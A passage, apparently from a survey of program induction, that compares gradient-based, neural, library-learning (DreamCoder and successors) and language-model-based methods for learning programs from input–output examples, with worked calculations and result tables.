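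Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016), in *TerpreT*, tested how well this works with many choices at once. They created a language for describing a task once and giving it to several solvers. One solver used gradient descent. The others included Z3, a general constraint solver, and Sketch, a program synthesis tool built on constraint solving. The 12 tasks covered Turing machines, logic circuits and two low-level programming languages, and every method except gradient descent had a four-hour limit.

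Sketch solved all 12 tasks. Gradient descent solved only six of them even once, although Gaunt and colleagues tried 120 combinations of settings with 20 random starts each.

| Task | Gradient descent, successful runs with the best settings | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine that inverts bits | 100% | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Turing machine that subtracts 1 | 25% | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Circuit that adds three bits | none | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
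| Assembly program that subtracts 1 | none | over 4 hours | 69 s |

Gradient descent often got stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the fit worse even though a much better solution exists. Gaunt and colleagues studied this with a string of unknown bits, where the only data is whether each pair of neighbours matches. Suppose all neighbours should match. The left half of the string may settle on 0s and the right half on 1s, with a bit in the middle stuck halfway. Moving that bit towards 0 improves the match on its left but worsens the one on its right. Only changing half the string would help, but no small step towards that improves the fit. In the basic version, the share of successful runs fell from 100% with 4 bits to 14% with 16 and zero with 32. The longer version of *TerpreT* (2016) suggests that gradient descent works best when there are many redundant ways to represent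 the same program.

*DeepCoder*, which had several of the same authors, also argued that gradient descent of this kind starts from scratch on every task, so solving a thousand problems doesn't make the next one easier. That was one reason to train a network to guide a symbolic search instead. But Gaunt and colleagues had tested only the search for small, exact programs, and they remained optimistic about gradients for tasks that involve perception.

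Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, applied the same idea to inductive logic programming. Their system generates many possible rules from a template and gives each one an adjustable weight instead of simply including or excluding it. It applies the weighted rules repeatedly to the known facts, compares the conclusions with the examples, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. One task is to define even numbers given only the relations "is zero" and "is the next number after". The system has to invent the relation "is two more than" and use it in a recursive definition: zero is even, and so is any number two more than an even number.

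The system performed reasonably well with up to 20% of the examples mislabelled. Symbolic systems such as MaxSynth can handle wrong labels too, but this system could also learn from images when connected to a digit-reading network. It used so much memory that its rules were limited to relations between at most two things. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) describes a newer system of this type and reports that it recovers correct rules more reliably than earlier gradient-based systems when a moderate share of the labels are wrong.

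### No program at all

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) gave a neural network an external memory. An ordinary computer reads one memory cell at a time, whereas the Neural Turing Machine reads a weighted average of all the cells, perhaps 90% of one and 10% of another. It also spreads its writes across the cells by weight. Gradient descent can therefore train the whole machine. It learned simple procedures such as copying and sorting from examples, but these are stored in the network's weights rather than as readable code.

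The memory helped the machine to generalise. According to *Survey of reasoning using Neural networks* (2017), a machine trained to copy sequences of up to 20 items could also copy much longer ones, while an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, quickly got worse beyond 20. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) found that the machine learned the copying task four to five times faster than an LSTM, but learned a task that required repeated copying only 1.44 times faster.

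Evans and Grefenstette point out that networks of this kind generalise only to a limited extent. A network that has learned to add 10-digit numbers may manage 20 digits but do badly with 100. An explicit program for addition doesn't have this problem, because it repeats the same steps however long the numbers are.

A Neural Turing Machine also needs many examples for each task it learns. Devlin, Bunel and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Program Meta-Induction*, tried to reduce this number by training one network on many tasks. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and places markers. The network receives five pairs of grids, from before and after the same hidden program has run, and predicts the result for a new grid without being given the program or generating it.

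This network was the best of four methods when a new task came with 1 to 20 examples. With 20 to 100, training the network further on the new task helped. With 1,000 to 10,000, starting from a network trained on a single related task was better, and with more than 10,000, training a new network from scratch worked just as well. The general network's success with few examples depended on earlier training on a million other Karel tasks, and its accuracy dropped considerably when Devlin, Bunel and colleagues reduced that number to 100,000. The test set had only 25 tasks.

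The RobustFill study compared writing a program with predicting the output directly, using nearly identical networks. The program-writing network, which could test its candidate programs, solved 81% of the spreadsheet tasks completely, compared with 53% for the direct predictor. But the direct predictor got some outputs right on another 33% of tasks, while the program-writing network was partly right on fewer than 10%. A user who wants a whole column filled correctly would prefer the program, while direct prediction might be good enough for suggestions in single cells.

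### Learning the language as well

All the methods that produce a program need someone to provide a language for it. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, published in April 2026, present a system that learns its own. Their Neural Language Interpreter consists of two networks that train together on input–output examples:

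1. The inductor reads the examples and writes a program as a short sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 512. The tokens have no meaning at the start.
2. The interpreter applies the tokens to the input one at a time, and each token changes the result of the one before. One token means "do nothing", so programs can vary in length.

During training, the inductor outputs a blend of tokens at each position so that gradient descent can work. A temperature setting starts high, which keeps the blends loose, and falls gradually until each blend is close to a single token. On one task, lowering the temperature over 1,000 training steps led to complete failure, while lowering it over 10,000 or more gave perfect accuracy on familiar problems. Training also penalises the use of many different tokens, to encourage the system to reuse tokens.

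On a new task, the system makes many random variations of the inductor's first program, runs them on the given examples, and uses gradient descent to improve the fit. Macfarlane and colleagues tested this method on problems that differed systematically from the training data.

| Training tasks | Test tasks | First program only | After gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift a sequence by 1 to 5 places | Shift by 6 to 10 | 0% | 99% |
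| Shift by 7 to 9 places | Shift by 1 to 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Single operations | Combinations of operations | 17% | 91% |

None of the other neural methods that Macfarlane and colleagues tried got above 3% on the longer shifts or 29% on the combinations. The learned tokens help explain the difference. In the first task, token 231 came to mean "shift by one" and token 476 "shift by two". For a shift of eight places, which the system had never seen, the search found a program that uses token 231 four times and token 476 twice. When the team removed either the step-by-step execution or the discrete tokens, average accuracy on unfamiliar problems fell from 97% to 5% or less.

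These results improve on gradient descent's earlier results, but they don't overturn *TerpreT*'s comparison. Gaunt and colleagues gave every solver a fixed language, whereas here the language developed together with the gradient search that uses it. Macfarlane and colleagues also didn't test a constraint solver on their shifting and combining tasks. Their search took a lot of computation, with 100 steps from each of 8,192 starting points, or 819,200 steps, for each combining task. The training set contained a little over 20 kinds of operation, so a symbolic search that already had them as primitives could try every pair in several hundred tests, though learning the operations from examples was the harder achievement.

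On list-processing tasks in the *DeepCoder* language, the system did about as well as ExeDec, which learns from both the true programs and examples. The system handled longer programs and new combinations of operations better than a similar system without discrete tokens, but it did worse when familiar kinds of operation appeared in a new order.

The learned programs are easier to inspect than the weights of a Neural Turing Machine, though less exact than ordinary code. A token's meaning is stored in the interpreter's weights, so a reader has to run the token to find out what it does. The final program may still contain blends of tokens, because the system doesn't round each blend to a single token before running the program. The language has no conditional branches, and its operations can't take a number as an argument. It therefore has no general "shift by k" instruction, so a program has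 to build each larger shift out of smaller ones.

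## Learning a library of reusable functions

The Neural Language Interpreter rebuilds each larger shift from smaller ones. A learner could instead store the combination as a new function and call it from then on. The functions a learner adds to its starting language make up its library. A good library shortens the programs a domain needs, so people no longer have to design a special language for each domain by hand.

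### Teaching through a sequence of problems

Solomonoff (1956), in *An Inductive Inference Machine*, planned a machine that would keep the abstractions that had worked and combine them into new ones. He circulated the draft at that year's Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence. The machine is given correctly worked problems, written as small grids of symbols, and must fill in the missing symbols in new grids. In some problems, "=" stands before a row of 0s and 1s, and the row below is a copy. In others, "∼" stands before the row, and the row below has the 0s and 1s swapped.

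The machine looks for patterns of symbols that have held without exception so far, such as "a 1 has a 1 below it". Solomonoff worked through its responses to 20 problems. Patterns of two symbols are enough for the first few, which all involve copying. These patterns fail on the "∼" problems, so the machine tries patterns of three symbols and finds that a 1 in the first place of the lower row has a 0 above it if "∼" comes before that 0. Two problems later, the missing symbol is one place further along, and the machine reuses the group "∼, with a 0 above a 1", changing only the spacing.

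Solomonoff admitted that the search was exhaustive and not very efficient, and that one wrong example could destroy much of the machine's ability to predict. The machine also tended to learn something simpler than its teacher intended. In two later problems, for example, it ignored the "∼" and filled the gap by looking at neighbouring columns.

His later design replaced such patterns with programs. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff describes a system that uses Levin search to solve one problem after another. After each success, it compresses all the solutions found so far and uses the regularities to update the probabilities that guide the next search. If a program has probability p and takes t seconds to test, finding it takes about t/p seconds. If t is one microsecond and p is 10^−16, the search takes more than 300 years. If earlier solutions let the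 system describe the program in half as many bits, p rises to 10^−8 and the search takes 100 seconds.

Solomonoff called t/p the conceptual jump size of a problem, and a good training sequence keeps each jump small enough for the machine to make. A teacher can design such a sequence by starting with a hard problem whose solution is known, splitting the solution into simpler functions, and inventing a problem for each. The teacher then presents the problems in reverse order. This method makes learning feasible, but the teacher has to know in advance roughly which functions the machine should discover. The machine also needs a compressor that can recognise useful subfunctions, and Solomonoff thought existing compressors did this only to some extent.

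### Stored code and the Towers of Hanoi

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber tested a related system on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks, but a short recursive program can generate it.

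The system permanently stores the programs that solve its tasks. When a new task arrives, it spends half its time on extensions of the latest program. It tests these only on the new task, because the stored part already solves the earlier ones. It spends the other half on new programs, which it tests on every task so far. Either kind of program can call stored code, or copy and edit it.

Without preparation, the system did not get beyond three disks of the Towers of Hanoi in a week. Schmidhuber therefore first trained it to print n 1s followed by n 2s. After about 0.3 days, it found a recursive program that worked for every n up to 30. It then took another two to three days to find a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

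The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier recursive program, and the other seven solve the puzzle. This increase made the whole program about 2,000 times as probable as the last seven instructions would have been on their own. The Hanoi program never calls the earlier one, so the system reused the knowledge that certain instructions are good for building recursive functions, but not the function itself.

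Schmidhuber also helped the system considerably by supplying an instruction that moves a disk and others that swap the roles of the pegs, and by raising the starting probabilities of the instructions most relevant to the puzzle. The system can't invent easier problems for itself, and working through a badly chosen sequence of problems can take longer than solving the final one directly.

Eyal Dechter and colleagues removed the need for an ordered sequence in 2013 with the Exploration-Compression algorithm, which works on a whole set of tasks at once (Dechter, 2018, *Using the Language of Thought*). In the exploration step, it lists the most probable programs and notes which tasks they solve. In the compression step, it adds useful fragments of the solutions to the library, which makes programs that use them more probable in the next round. In one experiment, a single search through 150,000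 expressions solved only 3% of the tasks. Repeated rounds did much better, and came closer to 100% when each round covered more programs. But in an experiment on logical functions, most of the ten runs got stuck at around 50%. The algorithm learns only from tasks it has already solved, so its library may suit those tasks and not help with the rest.

### DreamCoder's three phases

DreamCoder extended this cycle with a better way to find reusable code and a neural network to guide the search. This network, called the recognition model, takes a task's examples and predicts which programs are likely to solve it. Ellis and colleagues typically gave the system 100 to 200 training tasks from one domain.

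In the equations below, x is a task, ρ is a program, L is the current language including its library, and Q is the recognition model. "Arg max" means the choice that maximizes the expression after it.

1. Wake: ρₓ = arg max over ρ of P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L), for each task x
2. Abstraction: L = arg max over L of P(L) × ∏ₓ max P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L), where the inner maximum is over rewritten versions ρ of the solution ρₓ
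3. Dreaming: train Q so that Q(ρ | x) ≈ P(ρ | x, L), where x is a training task or one generated from L

**Wake.** The first equation is Bayes' rule without the constant Z, and its prior favours programs that are short in the current language. The system lists programs in order of their probability under the recognition model and runs them on the examples. For each task, it keeps the working programs with the highest posterior probability, up to a maximum of five.

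**Abstraction.** The system looks for a library that makes these solutions shorter. Taking −log₂ of the second equation gives a total description length, the number of bits for the library plus the number for the rewritten solutions. A new function is worth adding only if it shortens the solutions by more bits than it adds to the library.

In the toy language, each of the eight symbols takes 3 bits. Suppose the learner has solved three tasks with `(cons 1 (reverse (sort x)))` and the same program with `2` or `3` in place of `1`. Each solution has five symbols, so the three take 45 bits. The learner could define a function `down` as `reverse` applied to `sort`, which takes about 6 bits. Each solution then has only four symbols, such as `(cons 1 (down x))`, but with nine symbols in the language, each one takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The new total is 6 + 3 × 12.68 = 44.0 bits, so adding the function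 saves about 1 bit. With only two of these tasks, the total would have risen from 30 bits to 31.4.

Here the shared code is easy to see because `(reverse (sort x))` appears in every solution, but it is often less obvious. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. Both go through the list item by item, but they apply different operations. DreamCoder can rewrite both programs using a general function that takes an operation as an argument and applies it to every item in a list. This function is `map`, a standard tool in modern programming.

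A program can be rewritten in infinitely many ways, so DreamCoder limits the number of evaluation steps between the old version and the new one. Even with this limit, the `map` example has about 10^14 possible rewritings. DreamCoder stores them in a version space, as FlashFill does with programs. This version space represents all 10^14 rewritings with about a million nodes, and DreamCoder can build it in minutes. Ellis and colleagues estimate that listing and searching the rewritings one by one would take centuries.

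**Dreaming.** A few hundred tasks are too few to train a large neural network, so the system makes up more. It generates random programs from the library and runs them on inputs from the training tasks to create new problems. The network trains half on these "fantasies" and half on tasks the system solved during its waking phase.

In the older wake–sleep method for training neural networks, the network would learn to predict the random program that generated each problem. DreamCoder instead searches for the most probable program that solves the problem and trains the network to predict that one. If the random program is `(reverse (reverse (reverse x)))`, the network should learn to answer `(reverse x)`. This teaches the network to concentrate its probability on one simple version of each solution rather than spreading it over many equivalent ones.

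All three traditions contribute to the system, although the abstraction phase does not use the network.

| Phase | Symbolic part | Bayesian part | Neural part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | writing programs and running them | scoring by prior and likelihood | ordering the candidates |
| Abstraction | rewriting solutions to expose shared code | deciding which functions are worth adding | none |
| Dreaming | creating and solving new problems | defining the posterior to approximate | learning to approximate it |

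DreamCoder uses the same prior to rank programs in the wake phase and to generate dreams, and it derives its rule for adding functions directly from a prior over libraries. Probability theory therefore does more than redescribe the other parts of the system, which makes DreamCoder better evidence for a shared framework than *DeepCoder*'s division of labour. However, DreamCoder's inference is only approximate, since it keeps at most five solutions per task and considers only limited rewritings.

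### Fewer calls, more choices

A library makes programs shorter but gives the search more options at each step. DreamCoder's program for sorting lists has five function calls when written with its learned library and 32 when written in the starting language. The system first learned `filter`, which keeps the items that meet a condition, and used it to build a function that finds the largest item in a list. It then used that function to build one that finds the nth largest item. The sorting program takes the nth largest item for each n.

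In a simplified count that ignores arguments, suppose the starting language has 16 functions, so each call takes 4 bits to specify. The longer version, with 32 calls, then takes 128 bits. Adding 20 library functions raises the length of each call to log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, but the shorter version has only five calls and takes about 26 bits. There are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, sequences of 32 calls in the starting language, compared with about 60 million sequences of five calls in the larger one. The real gap is even wider, because a program also needs the right arguments. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the 32-call version would take more than 10^72 years.

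DreamCoder found the short version in less than ten minutes. In a separate comparison, plain enumeration tested up to 400 million programs in 24 hours, and at that speed testing 67 million would take about four hours. In the simplified count, the recognition model would have to save only about 5 bits over the whole program to account for the rest of the speed-up, compared with more than 100 bits without the library.

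Library learning reduces the depth of the search when a task can use the learned functions, but slows the search when it can't. A program with five calls to the original functions grows from 20 bits to 26, so a search guided only by the prior takes 64 times as long. The recognition model can reduce this slowdown by giving irrelevant functions a low probability, which reduces the effective breadth of the search.

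### What DreamCoder achieved

These results date from 2020, before language models became a common source of candidate programs.

| Domain | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 108 test problems | 3.7% solved before learning, 79.6% after |
| Drawing pictures | 160, half for testing | nearly 100% of test tasks |
| Building block towers | 107, half for testing | nearly 100% of test tasks |
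| Physics | 60 laws and identities | 93% learned after eight cycles |
| Basic recursive programming | 20 | all solved, in about five days on 64 CPUs |

The text-editing problems came from a 2017 program synthesis competition, and DreamCoder had ten minutes for each. The winning program, CVC4, solved 82.4% with an hour and eight CPUs per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% when given the same resources. The competition supplied a different hand-made set of primitives for each problem, but DreamCoder used a single library that it had learned from 128 other tasks. Specialised tools such as FlashFill could already solve nearly all of these problems, so DreamCoder's advance was that people had to write much less of the language by hand.

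For the physics tasks, the starting language had arithmetic and a few general functions for processing lists, but no vectors. DreamCoder first learned the building blocks of vector algebra and then used them to express physical laws. It also learned a general form for inverse-square laws, which it used for Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. However, each task gave it numbers that fit one known equation. DreamCoder had to find that equation, but it did not have to decide what to measure or separate the effects of different laws, which are large parts of a physicist's work.

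In the recursive tasks, Ellis and colleagues tested how little a learner could start with by giving DreamCoder only a small subset of the functions in the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and a general mechanism for recursion. DreamCoder learned `fold`, which reduces a list to a result one item at a time, and `unfold`, which builds a list one item at a time. It then defined its other recursive functions, including `map`, in terms of these two. The 20 introductory exercises took about a year of CPU time. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning so much from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and recommended starting with richer libraries.

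The full system solved more test tasks in every domain than versions without the recognition model or without library learning. It also did better than versions that stored whole solutions as new functions without compressing them, which suggests that the system needs to find the parts that solutions share as well as remember the solutions. Exploration-Compression and a network trained in the style of RobustFill also did worse, as did 24 hours of enumeration per task. On drawing and tower building, none of the alternatives solved more than 60% of the test tasks.

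The network also helped the library grow. Systems with a recognition model built deeper libraries, in which functions call other learned functions through more layers. Library depth correlated strongly with the share of tasks solved (r = 0.79). This correlation doesn't show that depth causes success, since solving more tasks also gives the system more material for its library. The comparisons between the full system and versions with parts removed are better evidence.

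DreamCoder doesn't need a teacher to put the tasks in order, because it tries random batches and learns from whatever it can solve. But some tasks must be easy enough to solve at the start, or it has no solutions to compress. People still choose the set of tasks, the starting language and the form of the network for each domain. These choices take less work than designing a complete language, but they can determine whether learning starts.

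### Faster and broader compression

Later work tried to make the abstraction phase faster. In *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022) point out that DreamCoder's refactoring is hard to scale to larger collections of longer programs. Their tool, Stitch, starts with an unfinished function, fills in its gaps step by step, and checks where each version matches the existing programs, instead of rewriting every program in every possible way. This resembles top-down program search, except that the target is a function that many programs can share.

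Stitch matches code by its form, so it can miss shared functions that a little algebra would reveal. *babble* (2022) gives the example of 2 + 1 and 1 + 3. Both add 1 to a number, because 1 + 3 equals 3 + 1, but a method that only compares symbols can't find the shared function "add 1". *babble* lets the user supply equations such as a + b = b + a, then stores many equivalent versions of each program in a compact graph and looks for patterns that the programs share. The user has to know which equations hold in the domain, so the method still requires some hand design.

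Most of these tools work on languages similar to Lisp, whose regular structure makes repeated code easy to find. *Leroy* (Bellur, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2024) extended Stitch to a subset of Python by translating programs into a Lisp-like form and back. On a large collection of programs, this shrank the code by a factor of only 1.04, and the shortened code and the library together were slightly larger than the original code. Under DreamCoder's objective, which penalizes larger libraries, the new functions would not have been worth adding. The gain from library learning therefore depends on how much repetition the programs contain, and programs for a set of related tasks, such as DreamCoder's, are likely to contain a lot.

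Other researchers added natural language to library learning. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) used descriptions of the training tasks to learn the library and the search model, which then worked on new tasks without descriptions. Gabriel Grand and colleagues introduced LILO in 2023. It uses a language model to propose programs and, according to *Atomic Units of X* (2026), combines this with symbolic compression and automatic documentation of the library. The symbolic method therefore still selects the code to share, while the language model helps to write and explain it.

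All these methods compress past solutions, which is the best policy only if future tasks are similar to past ones. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies how people and models build libraries when tasks arrive one at a time and the kinds of task change. It also cites a 2020 study in which DreamCoder-style learning explained part of how people reuse abstractions, but needed further assumptions, such as a preference for efficient movements, to match their behaviour.

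### Libraries that nobody borrows from

In several newer systems, a language model writes new functions, stores them and decides when to use them. Two of these systems reportedly achieved better results on mathematics. LEGO-Prover writes computer-checkable proofs and stores lemmas, which are small theorems that help prove larger ones. TroVE writes Python programs to solve problems and stores helper functions.

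Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether LEGO-Prover and TroVE reused what they had stored. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. In the published logs of its successful attempts, 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts, but only one of these appeared word for word in more than one solution, and it appeared in two. TroVE ended up with 15 functions for 3,201 test questions. It reused a function that checks for prime numbers in two correct solutions and one that checks for perfect squares in one.

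They then prevented reuse. When TroVE could no longer import functions from its library but still made 15 attempts per question, its accuracy rose on three of the four subjects tested and fell slightly on the other. A version of LEGO-Prover that could not share anything between problems solved only one fewer than the original, although that test covered just 12 problems.

Stored lemmas might still have helped as examples to adapt. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) measured how much of each lemma would have to change to appear in a proof. Lemmas that LEGO-Prover had retrieved for a problem resembled parts of the problem's proof more closely than other lemmas did. But when they counted only lemmas that resembled parts of two or more proofs, the retrieved ones had no advantage. LEGO-Prover seemed to be writing lemmas that were each useful for only one problem.

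LEGO-Prover's better scores came from more computation. With GPT-4o, each of its attempts used about six times as much computation as an attempt by a simpler system without a library. On a sample of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler system 23.1% when each had 50 attempts. With nine attempts, which used about as much computation as the simpler system's 50, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8%.

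*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with TroVE. The original comparison gave TroVE 20% accuracy and direct prompting 12%. Direct prompting reached 24% when it had 15 attempts per question, as TroVE did. The re-evaluation also corrected an error in how TroVE chose its final answer, which raised TroVE's accuracy to 25%. The remaining difference of one percentage point wasn't statistically significant.

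These studies leave open whether language models can learn a useful library. They tested two systems, mostly with small or now outdated models, and the tasks may have offered little to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE were too varied and that Python's standard libraries already covered most of what the questions had in common. In their 2025 paper, they recommend handing the refactoring to a symbolic method, as LILO does, or training models specifically for it.

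*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, April 2026) is the most direct reply to the critics, and one of them, Xujie Si, is a coauthor. It applies DreamCoder's cycle to theorem proving. In the wake phase, a language model tries to prove a set of training theorems with the current library and breaks the harder ones into smaller steps. In the sleep phase, the system groups the intermediate results by meaning, and the model writes more general lemmas for each group. The system adds only lemmas that it can formally prove, removes near-duplicates, and drops the least used lemmas when the library is full. Each library has fewer than 100 lemmas.

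Zhang and colleagues tested the libraries on new theorems in three fields. On average, DreamProver used 58% of the lemmas, and they contributed to 71% of its successful proofs.

| Field | Lemmas in the library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Theorems proved | Proved with a lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 104 of 154 | 71 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 37 of 104 | 29 |
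| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 26 of 43 | 18 |

The lemmas came from separate training problems, so even a single use on a test theorem shows some transfer from training. But repeated use was common only for inequalities. In number theory, 29 lemmas were used a total of 37 times, so at least 21 were used only once.

The choice of lemmas also mattered on the inequality problems. DreamProver proved 104 theorems with its full method, 76 with only one round of learning, and 55 without a library. With one round and no grouping of similar results, the library became too large and the total fell to 53, slightly worse than having no library. DreamProver proved 61 when it retrieved lemmas in much the same way as LEGO-Prover. DreamCoder's search faces a similar trade-off, because each additional function makes the useful ones harder to find.

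DreamProver's results also partly address the objection about computation. It used 48% fewer output tokens per problem than Hilbert, the best earlier system in the comparison, when both ran on the same language model. That figure covers only proving the test theorems. Building the library takes five further rounds of proving and abstraction, so the method saves computation overall only if people use the library on enough theorems.

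## Language models as a source of candidate programs

DreamCoder starts with a few primitives and builds a separate language for each domain. A language model trained on large amounts of human code can instead write Python, which covers all of those domains and already has functions for sorting, filtering and reversing. Such a model helps with both obstacles Ellis named in his thesis: the need for a strong prior over infinitely many programs and the difficulty of searching them. The model's probabilities can serve as the prior, and sampling from it produces whole programs to test. However, the model may give an incorrect program a higher probability than the correct one, or may never generate the correct one at all.

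### A prior learned from human code

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a program is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its description length is −log₂ of that product.

Suppose a Python function has 12 tokens. If all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely at every step, encoding the function would take 12 × 15.6 = 187 bits. If the model gives each actual token a probability of 1/2, encoding it takes only 12 bits. Common ways of writing code therefore have short descriptions, even when they contain many symbols.

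*Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) gives an example in which the learner sees NY → New York, CA → California and AK → Alaska, and the model writes a program with a table that includes other states, such as Alabama. A prior based on symbol count would assign higher probability to a table with just the three states in the examples. For a language model, the rest of the list is easy to predict after the first few entries, so the full table takes few extra bits. A hand-designed language could only match this if its designer had built in the states.

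Solomonoff came to see the choice of universal machine as a way to include prior knowledge. A language model contains a lot of such knowledge, but researchers can't read its assumptions as they can read a grammar. Those assumptions also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Chan and Cotterell varied the prompt and the randomness of the sampling, accuracy on 100 problems varied by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model.

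### Proposing, running and revising

The simplest way to use a language model for program induction has three steps:

1. Show the model the examples and sample many programs.
2. Run each program on the example inputs and discard it if any output is wrong.
3. Return one of the programs that remain.

RobustFill worked in much the same way, but with a network trained for a single small language. Li and Ellis tried the method with general code models and found that pretrained ones did poorly, but fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of task) helped a great deal. Fine-tuning required many programs paired with inputs and outputs, and no such collection existed. So they had a language model write new programs and inputs in the style of a few seed problems (50 for the list tasks), and ran the programs to get the outputs. This resembles DreamCoder's dreaming phase, but the made-up programs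 come from a language model instead of a grammar.

The largest fine-tuned model got every held-out output right on 82% of text-editing problems, compared with 33% for FlashFill in Excel. A fine-tuned model also solved 90% of the test problems in a drawing domain, more than DreamCoder did, although the model received each picture as a grid of text characters.

The fine-tuned models almost never wrote a correct program on the first try. They typically needed tens or hundreds of samples, which took a few minutes per problem on one graphics processor. This is a tiny number of samples compared with the size of the search space. Li and Ellis found that neither a program's length nor its probability before the model saw the examples was a good guide to the number of samples needed. Its probability given the examples was a better guide, so the model was using the examples and not just guessing common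 programs. This doesn't explain why the model finds some problems harder than others, whereas in a search that lists programs from shortest to longest, problems are harder when their solutions are longer.

The models also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. A smaller model's accuracy on one set of text-editing problems was 76% when its seed problems came from the same collection, but 59% when they came from an easier one. Li and Ellis then had the model attempt the unfamiliar problems, added any solutions to the seed set, and retrained it. This roughly tripled the number of long drawing programs it could find, but didn't help with problems very different from those it could already sometimes solve. Library learners such as Exploration-Compression have the same limitation.

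A language model can also state its hypotheses in ordinary language before writing code. Given [1 2 3] → [3 2 1], it might write "reverse the list" and "put the numbers in descending order". These sentences can express an idea without the details of code, but an interpreter can't run them, so the model translates each one into Python for the interpreter to test. If a program fails, the fault may lie in the idea or only in the translation, and the model can use the wrong output to revise either the sentence or the code. Li and Ellis cite several studies of language models that form hypotheses from examples, all of which found it valuable to translate the hypotheses into programs.

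Chan and Cotterell cite a 2024 system by Piriyakulkij and colleagues that applies this approach to a game like Zendo. The system keeps several possible rules in ordinary language and picks the experiment that should reveal the most about which rule is right.

### Ten examples are often too few

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models without fine-tuning them for the task. In each problem, the model tries to reproduce a hidden Python function, one of 1,114 taken from collections of programming exercises. The model starts with ten input-output examples and may request more by choosing inputs, up to a total of 30. It may also submit a program for checking up to twice. A testing tool looks for an input on which the program and the hidden function give different outputs, and shows the model any it finds. No tool can find every difference, so passing the check doesn't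 prove that the program is right.

The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 52.7% of the problems, a strong result for early 2025, though much stronger models have come out since. When also given each function's real name, such as `is_palindrome`, o3-mini solved 59.5%. The names more than doubled the smallest model's score, from 4.8% to 11.0%. A test of learning from examples therefore has to hide the names.

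The study also measured how often programs that fit the examples were wrong. Across the versions with and without names, o3-mini's first program fitted all ten examples in 1,506 cases, but the testing tool found a mistake in 640 of them (42%). Running a program on the examples is a useful filter, but with only ten examples, many wrong programs pass.

Some of these mistakes are debatable. In one case, the hidden function turned a list into a set to check whether all its items were different. The model's program compared the items in pairs and gave the right answer on every example. The testing tool then found an input whose items Python can't put in a set, so the hidden function stopped with an error while the model's program returned an answer. The model rewrote its program to use a set and passed, though a user might well have preferred the first version.

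Allowing o3-mini to see 30 examples instead of 10 raised its success rate from 51.3% to 56.1% across both versions. Wei and colleagues let the model choose the inputs, and a badly chosen input, such as [1 2 3] in the first toy example, adds little information.

### Choosing the most informative question

Chan and Cotterell use Bayes' rule to choose the inputs. Their method combines all three traditions. A language model supplies the prior and the candidate programs, a Python interpreter determines exactly what each program does, and probability theory decides what to ask and when to stop. It works as follows:

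1. A language model writes 64 test inputs. Two programs belong to the same class if they give the same outputs on all 64.
2. The language model reads the starting examples and writes 64 candidate programs. Those that contradict the examples get a weight of zero, and the rest start with equal weights. A class's share of the total weight estimates its probability.
3. The algorithm stops if one class has more than half of the weight, and returns a program from that class.
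4. Otherwise it picks the test input whose output should reveal the most about which class is right, and asks the user for that output.
5. It sets the weight of every program that disagrees with the answer to zero, and goes back to step 3.

A program's probability in step 2 already depends on the starting examples, so it is a prior only with respect to the questions that follow.

Suppose the starting example is [1 2 3] → [3 2 1] and the candidate programs fall into four classes. The table shows what each class would output for three possible questions.

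| Class | Probability | [4 7] | [5 2 9] | [5 2 9 4] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the list | 0.4 | [7 4] | [9 2 5] | [4 9 2 5] |
| Sort downwards | 0.3 | [7 4] | [9 5 2] | [9 5 4 2] |
| Swap the first and last items | 0.2 | [7 4] | [9 2 5] | [4 2 9 5] |
| Always return [3 2 1] | 0.1 | [3 2 1] | [3 2 1] | [3 2 1] |
| **Expected information** | | 0.47 bits | 1.30 bits | 1.85 bits |

An answer with probability q gives −log₂ q bits of information, and the bottom row shows the average over the possible answers. The input [4 7] is a poor question because the answer will be [7 4] with probability 0.9. The algorithm picks [5 2 9 4], for which all four classes give different outputs, so any of those answers leaves only one class.

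After a few answers, most of the 64 programs may have a weight of zero. The algorithm then samples new ones, and this time the prompt includes the answers so far, which makes programs that fit them more common. But the new prompt also changes how often each of those programs appears. To correct for this, each program that fits gets the weight

(probability under the original prompt) / (probability under the new prompt)

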